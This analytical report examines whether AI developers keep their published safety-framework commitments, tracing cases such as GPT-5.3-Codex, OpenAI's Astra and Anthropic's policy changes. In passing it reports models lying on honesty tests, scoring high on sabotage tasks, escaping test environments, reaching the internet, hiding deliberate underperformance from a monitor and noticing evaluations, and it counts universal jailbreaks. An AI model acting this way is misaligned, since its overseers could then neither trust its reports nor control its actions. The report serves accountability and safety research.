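xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set the simplest rule in the table. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports xAI's explanation that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models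 do.

The rule specified a test, a limit and a consequence, but xAI could still decide which models it covered after seeing the score. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have tuned it to pass.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model to pass all three of the company's cyber tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability because it couldn't rule that out, though it didn't consider the results proof. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and set up a program for vetted security professionals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access for outside software,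 which would have let users automate the model at scale.

At this level, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken both its own framework and Senate Bill 53, which since January had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

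OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had found no such ability in proxy tests, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI did not claim to have met the requirement another way, and it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only afterwards, was not adequate for a formal report on safeguards against those risks.

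The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards has no such condition. In OpenAI's defense, each safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, so the condition could apply to the safeguards too.

But another part of the framework counts against this reading. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments it might make to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm. If GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, OpenAI could have made that argument in a safeguards report and had its advisers assess it. Under the framework, a lack of autonomy therefore looks more like a way to meet the requirement than a reason to skip it.

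Other readers interpreted the text the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post written before the dispute, describes cyber as the only category that triggers these safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote after the launch that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it hadn't found evidence of it. OpenAI said it had no robust test for autonomy. The evidence in its system card is mixed:

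- OpenAI itself wrote that the model's steady progress through multi-step attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's AI testing center saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- The model failed two new scenarios that required it to evade defenses or hijack network traffic, and solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by Irregular, a security company.

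Under the framework, a model counts as autonomous only if it can carry out something like an entire severe cyberattack alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex may well have fallen short of that. But these results don't rule the ability out, and OpenAI would have needed the safeguards if it had applied the standard it used for cyber capability.

The missing safeguards were relevant to this model. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told it to sabotage AI research, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. But Apollo rarely saw it deceive people covertly, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested a low tendency to misbehave.

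The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the OpenAI models involved had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan it was carrying out a thorough review.

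The critics have the better reading of the framework. OpenAI could have changed the wording before the launch, but it announced its narrower interpretation in the same document where it disclosed the trigger.

### The follow-through rate

Under a strict definition, a company follows through if its own documents show that it carried out every part of the promised response before release. A lenient definition requires only that it carried out a substantial part, even if some of the response was late, missing or undated. Anthropic's November trigger has to be left out for now because most of the promised work has no deadline.

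Of the other seven, three meet the strict definition: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All but xAI's meet the lenient one. With so few cases, a single judgment can change the rate considerably:

| Way of counting | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Each threshold once | 3 of 7 (43%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Accepting OpenAI's reading of its framework | 4 of 7 (57%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
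| Accepting that xAI's limit did not apply | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Adding four repeat triggers | 7 of 11 (64%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Adding three hidden triggers with no response | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Two of the repeats are GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High for biology. The others are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the cyber alert threshold again. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, reports that Google kept its safeguards active for 3.1 Pro.

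The three hidden triggers are hypothetical, but they show how much the rate depends on what companies disclose. The seven cases aren't a random sample of all triggers, since we know about them mostly because the companies chose to announce them. Even if they were, the 95 percent interval around the strict rate would run from about 10 to 82 percent.

### What the rate can hide

Outsiders may never learn that a developer ignored a crossed threshold, because they can't search its test results the way hospital researchers can search patient records for dangerous signs that nobody reported to the emergency team.

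One possible example is Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think on February 12, 2026. Google had promised a further risk assessment whenever a new version performed materially better. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

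Gallagher infers that the update had been running on the newer model all along. If so, people used that model for a week before Google disclosed that it had reached the cyber alert. The added danger was probably small, since Gemini 3 Pro had reached the same alert and Google already had safeguards for it.

A company can also wait to declare a trigger until its safeguards are ready. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in January, but the company doesn't declare the trigger until June, when the safeguards are ready. The company's follow-through rate is 100 percent, even though the model was unprotected for five months.

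OpenAI's preparations for High cyber capability are consistent with this pattern, but also with responsible planning. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and expected models to cross the threshold soon. By December it was planning as though each new model could be High, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). In February it declared the threshold crossed and released safeguards that had taken months to build.

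The test scores don't settle whether OpenAI waited to rate a model High. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency test, which had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, the newer model succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the older one, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. Based on this test alone, OpenAI could almost as easily have rated the older model High. The jump from eight to 12 simulated network attacks is better evidence that the newer model was different.

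According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic also began preparing the protections early, even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. An auditor could compare the dates of internal test results with the dates when the safeguards were finished to tell whether a company prepared early or delayed declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

Changes to a threshold also affect the count. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on virology problems. Yet it did not reach the alert for weapons of mass destruction, because Google had revised its framework in September 2025 to focus more on expected real-world harm. Google kept its safeguards, so the change made no obvious difference to users, but it removed a possible trigger from the list.

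Finally, a safeguard can be in place without working well. The misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex count as delivered under either definition, but testers who spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in its monitoring system found six complete ones. Universal jailbreaks defeat the safeguards on many different requests. AISI developed another in about ten hours, which got forbidden answers to 78 percent of requests when given 200 tries at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could still catch people who used them by monitoring their accounts.

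### Pauses and delays that no threshold required

Companies have also held back models when no written threshold required it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was voluntary. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June and launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for broader use. Three days after that launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was complying with an order, so the suspension, like the April restriction, doesn't count as a kept promise.

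OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 because of something a model had already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, so a threshold based on those evaluations could not have triggered the pause. The company then used what it had learned to write new evaluations.

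After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then checked the remaining work case by case. The table counts the two-week training pause OpenAI disclosed in August as part of the response to Astra, although OpenAI attributed the pause both to this incident and to early evidence about Astra.

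From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them reached the internet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered only the run that caused the alert, and no capability threshold required the longer and broader pause.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited employees' use of the model and may extend the delay in January. Amodei explained that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model.

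Of these cases, this delay comes closest to being required by a written commitment, since Anthropic promises to keep or improve its protections against known weapons. If the new model's filters were worse than the existing ones, the policy would have required Anthropic to fix them. But Amodei described the standard as what "we believe more capable models require", which is a judgment rather than a threshold. Anthropic had declared three weeks earlier that it had met its automated research threshold, but that did not require a delay either.

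These actions were generally more disruptive than the responses in the table. Every model that reached a threshold by February 2026 went on the market, usually with new safeguards, while the later pauses stopped research or postponed a launch. A defender of discretion could reasonably conclude that executives do act on danger without a rule requiring it. Amodei also sees a benefit in acting voluntarily, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that responsible practices attract recruits and that competitors then copy those practices.

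Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often they follow through on voluntary pauses, because we know when a company paused but not how often its executives considered pausing and decided against it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and that neither was stopping.

### Pledges to the White House

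A study of an older set of promises covers more companies and has a clearer method. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

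The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models' weights, averaging 17 percent across its three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly don't develop their own models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it, to avoid helping thieves.

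A low score doesn't show that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues measured public evidence and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A high score is also limited because it relies on the company's own description of its work, as do most of the entries in the list of triggers. The two results also aren't directly comparable. Many of the White House indicators measure whether a company did something at all, such as paying outsiders to find flaws, while a threshold requires it to act at a particular moment, possibly just before a launch.

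The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company could earn a point for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they did to fulfill it and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

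## OpenAI's Astra from first alarm to release

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the highest level in its framework. The company gave dates for most of its steps from the first alarm on August 6, 2026 to the release on September 3, so we can compare what it did with what it had promised.

### What the framework prescribed

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

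OpenAI hadn't defined those standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level.

Another passage requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them.

The framework doesn't say whether the halt begins when OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical or only when it has concluded that it is. The framework also makes no exception for safety work, so a literal halt would have stopped the training that teaches a model to refuse requests for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the document, interpreted a critical capability to mean "do not train further" and, ideally, go back to an earlier version of the model.

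### August 7: a capability OpenAI couldn't rule out

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework commits it to public disclosure only for major releases, so it didn't have to announce this. It also voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

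OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Work that met the rules continued. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework, but the framework uses the word "halt".

Whether OpenAI had already departed from its framework depends on when the framework requires a halt. If it requires one only after a model is determined to be Critical, none was due yet, and OpenAI had followed the framework's instructions for a model that may reach that level. But six months earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. By the same standard, the halt should have started on August 7.

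Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, objected that the caution came late. OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, though with safeguards deliberately lowered.

### August 18: a pause, more monitoring and a promised rewrite

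Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run. In the meantime, staff trained and tested on a smaller scale. Many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense, and the framework should have included this kind of exception.

The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI now required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor it compares Astra with. The monitoring had covered all of Astra's tool use since August 7.

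The framework hadn't specified any of these measures, so OpenAI had to improvise to comply at all.

The company also announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching levels its writers had only imagined. That is a good reason for a rewrite, but the rewrite came later than OpenAI had planned, when the company could no longer rule out that Astra was already Critical.

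Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the slowdown as what OpenAI had always said it would do if capabilities outran safety and alignment. Helen Toner, a former board member, thought the pause was a good sign. In her view, companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which a fixed delay can't guarantee. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, also thought the effort was legitimate, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Judging whether a pause is long enough by Toner's test requires a safety standard, and OpenAI hadn't published one for Critical models.

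### September 1: the ruling

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way in. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

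The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also got a perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI thinks that score may be inflated because the benchmark uses old flaws, some of which the model had probably seen during training.

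The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems and flaws of "all severity levels", while OpenAI's own experts described one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but on September 1 it ruled that Astra had met the threshold. This counts against the fear that a company will always find a reason not to declare that a threshold has been met.

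By then, though, the ruling had little practical effect on OpenAI. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. On August 28, four days before the ruling, it had also restarted the large training run, one of several it had held back for future versions of Astra.

The restart is the hardest step to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, which would fit the framework if those requirements count as the missing Critical standard. But OpenAI didn't call them that in either August post, and its September post mostly describes goals. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for severe attacks, and must "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks the safeguards had to stop, how fast they had to work or who outside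 the company would check.

According to the system card, Astra broke into ten of 22 test targets modeled on software in OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. This result shows why protection during development mattered. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on that software alone, because further layers surround it.

### September 3: release with limits

OpenAI followed its written procedure for the release. Staff prepared a safeguards report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

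OpenAI mainly limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that attackers could use a flaw. A small group of testers got broader access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such exploits in the standard version and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. The effectiveness of this limit therefore depends largely on how well OpenAI vets the people it admits and protects their accounts. The framework already lists access for trusted users as an example of a safeguard at the High level, so OpenAI was extending an existing method.

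OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

The evidence that the safeguards work against misuse is fairly good. Without its outer layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

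There is weaker evidence that OpenAI could catch Astra itself misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one experiment, testers told each model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11 percent of the time. AISI also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

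OpenAI answers that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems when its assigned task was too hard, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognized that some of the tests were tests. In a simulation of internal coding work, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

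Monitoring in the released product also has gaps. The monitor runs while Astra works, so Astra could do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

That week, Altman wrote that caution was warranted and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* raised the possibility of rejecting the model altogether. The framework can't settle that disagreement because its only test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do.

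### The threshold or the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was already changing its practices when Astra's results came in, because a different model had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Some of what looks like a response to the threshold would probably have happened anyway.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Compared with the framework | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Restricted models on research computers and paused some training for two weeks | Improvised | The incident |
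| August 7 | Paused Astra work that broke the new security rules | Prescribed, as an extra safeguard during development | The threshold |
| August 7 | Let other Astra work continue | A departure, if the halt begins when OpenAI can't rule out Critical | Neither |
| By August 18 | Extended monitoring to all training and tests with tools on its strongest models | Improvised | The incident |
| August 18 | Announced a rewrite of the framework | A departure, because OpenAI had expected to finish an update earlier | Both |
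| August 28 | Restarted the large training run | A departure, unless the new requirements were the Critical standard | Neither |
| September 1 | Ruled that Astra was Critical | Prescribed | The threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra with limited access to its cyber abilities | Prescribed procedure, improvised standard | Mostly the threshold |

The two-week pause is the most disputable entry. On August 18, OpenAI attributed it to both events, but on September 1 it said the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The slowdown may also have begun before the alarm about Astra. Earlier in the week of August 7, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

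The wider monitoring is also clearly linked to the incident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't monitored the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

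OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and some clearly weren't. Because of the August 7 finding, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to cyber work, and monitored everything Astra did with tools. It would probably have tightened security for Astra even without the incident, but it might not have paused training on other models. If there had been no threshold, OpenAI might have released Astra sooner and with fewer limits.

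The two causes may also have reinforced each other. After such a public failure, it would have been awkward for OpenAI to announce that its next, more capable model was safely below Critical. The incident may have made the company more willing to reach an unfavorable conclusion about its own model, though nothing it has published confirms this.

### A halt with no standard to end it

The threshold was a useful alarm even though the response to it was unfinished, because it gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security around an unreleased model immediately and to tell the public about the model within a day.

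OpenAI's framework didn't give anyone a way to judge whether the pause was long enough. If it had required OpenAI to isolate every Critical training run, show that its monitors caught 95 percent of staged escape attempts, and have an outside tester confirm both, the board could have checked on August 28 whether those requirements had been met. Instead, OpenAI specified no standard for almost 16 months, then drew up its requirements in a few weeks while its largest training run was paused.

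OpenAI had no standard to revise after the incident. A defender of discretion could argue that rules from 2025 would have been worse, because they might have missed what OpenAI learned from the incident, such as the need to monitor ordinary research tests. That is a fair point, but it supports revising a standard after an incident rather than going without one. The new requirements also had at least one gap, because a model in training reached the internet 23 days after the restart and OpenAI had to pause again.

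The framework also lacks a Critical standard for biology, but OpenAI has started work on that one earlier. By September it was developing four detailed scenarios, had brought 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders together for two days, and was expanding its list of possible safeguards. Of OpenAI's four tests for Critical biology, Astra came closest to the threshold on one that asks a model to predict how well variants of a harmless virus will package their genetic material. It scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. OpenAI could still write the standard before the lack of one held up a training run.

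## Changing the commitment, and who can enforce it

A company can also change a commitment before having to keep it. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Less than nine months later, it declared that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The earlier policy had a very similar threshold, and Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves before training or releasing a model that crossed it, unless it used an exception.

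### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It was the last version to include this promise. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until the required security was in place.

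These steps covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic reached in May 2025. Anthropic had named the next level, ASL-4, for more dangerous models, but left the details for a later update. It promised to write them before training or deploying any model that needed them. If such a model had arrived before the details were written, Anthropic would have been in the same position as OpenAI with Astra, pausing work while it wrote the standard for resuming.

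The exception was in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, extended it to any competitor that met the conditions above.

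Since February 2026, Anthropic has made weaker promises by default and stronger ones only in some circumstances. The table compares the two policies for a model past the automated research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Earlier policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None will have such a model soon | Have the safeguards or pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk |
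| All of them have strong safeguards | Have the safeguards or pause | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| One is seriously endangering the world without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | No promise to delay, unless it has a clear lead |
| It can't tell | Have the safeguards or pause | No promise to delay |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack good information about its competitors. The earlier policy kept the safeguards in force when Anthropic was uncertain, whereas the current one leaves it free to continue.

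### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly provide the strongest safeguards alone. Together these made the collective action problem worse, since Anthropic couldn't expect its pause to persuade competitors or governments to follow.

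The old exception already dealt with reckless competitors, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund answer that using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot. The new policy requires more people to agree, but the temptation remains, because Anthropic can still make that argument if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

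A short pause may also be less damaging than the argument implies. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and still released Astra in September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the company's six-week delay and other limits. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a pause that lasts until someone invents a new safeguard would cost far more than a six-week delay.

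The argument that some safeguards are impossible is stronger, but Anthropic's example doesn't fully support it. The company cites RAND's finding that the fifth of its five security levels is "currently not possible". The old policy's next step, ASL-4, corresponded roughly to the fourth level, so the finding doesn't show that this step was out of reach. The fifth level could still have become relevant, because Anthropic had warned that a model past the research threshold might need more than ASL-4.

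Ambiguity had been manageable while the response was easy to carry out. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic simply applied the safeguards, at what it called reasonable cost. But its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Laboratory studies didn't help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

The possibility of a pause also discouraged staff from ruling honestly, as Karnofsky had found. Suppose staff would have declared half of all crossings under the old policy, and Anthropic would have acted on 90 percent of those. It would have responded to 45 percent of all crossings. If staff now declare 95 percent, Anthropic has to act on at least 47 percent of the declared crossings to respond as often. Removing the pause can therefore be worthwhile, but only if Anthropic still acts on honest declarations fairly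 often.

### A mixed verdict and a charge of bad faith

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also welcome the Risk Reports, especially because these cover internal models, and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

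Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. It would get less attention if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptable and then justified deployment. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They would have liked Anthropic to at least promise a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, whatever its competitors did.

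In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who doubted this hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course.

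Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed changes. Hubinger says he was describing the existing limits, not promising that they would never change. His colleague Sam Bowman says the company misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments let outsiders verify more.

The reply is correct about the text but doesn't fully answer the charge. People who worried about Anthropic's work had been told that it would stop under known conditions, and partly because of that, some of them took jobs there or held back criticism. A policy that a company can rewrite protects these people only if the company loses something by rewriting it. Anthropic did lose trust, and critics have more reason to doubt its next promise.

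Hardly any of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the policy. These positions are consistent, because a company can be right to change a rule and still owe something to the people who relied on it.

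### Telling learning from evasion

Anthropic wrote its 2023 rules for models nobody had built, so they were bound to need revision, and a change alone proves little. A change is easier to judge if we know how close the trigger was, whether the company followed the old rule until the change, whether it published its reasons and the exact differences in wording, and who approved the change. The table applies these questions to five changes. Information on the first four comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and its list of earlier amendments.

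| Change | How close was the trigger? | Did the company follow the old rule until then? | Published reasons | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | It had just missed the limit | Almost, three days late | Yes | Board |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no more promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | Under two months before its first ASL-3 model | Nothing was due yet | Yes | Board |
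| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | About a week before its first ASL-3 model | Nothing was due yet | Yes | Board |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no more promise to pause | Less than nine months before it declared the research threshold met | Apparently | Yes, at length | Board |
| OpenAI, February 2026: narrower reading of when it needs safeguards against misalignment | The same day | Probably not | Yes, but it left the framework's wording unchanged | Its own experts and advisers agreed |

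Timing is the best way to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's argument for the May 2025 change was plausible, since it held that an attacker was more likely to misuse a biology model through a jailbreak than to steal it with an insider's help. But Anthropic reached this conclusion about a week before the stricter wording would have applied to a product. The March change is also awkward, because Hubinger had cited the promise it altered as evidence that the policy was serious.

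The pause is harder to judge. Anthropic changed the policy before any pause was due, and it had just written a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with the old one. But it wrote that models had in some cases "clearly approached" its thresholds. The ruling on the research threshold relied partly on a forecast, so staff applying the old policy in November might not have declared the threshold met, particularly with a pause at stake. The February change therefore looks better than OpenAI's reinterpretation but worse than a routine correction.

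Publishing the reasons for a change is necessary but easy, since a company can nearly always find some. Marked-up copies are more useful because they let readers spot changes the company didn't mention, and Anthropic now provides them for new versions. Board approval is a weak test when every change passes it. Anthropic must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust can't block an amendment.

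Applying each change only from the next model onward would do more. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the stricter wording on insiders, and Anthropic could have relaxed it afterwards. A company that has found a real mistake loses little by waiting until the next model, unless following the old rule is dangerous.

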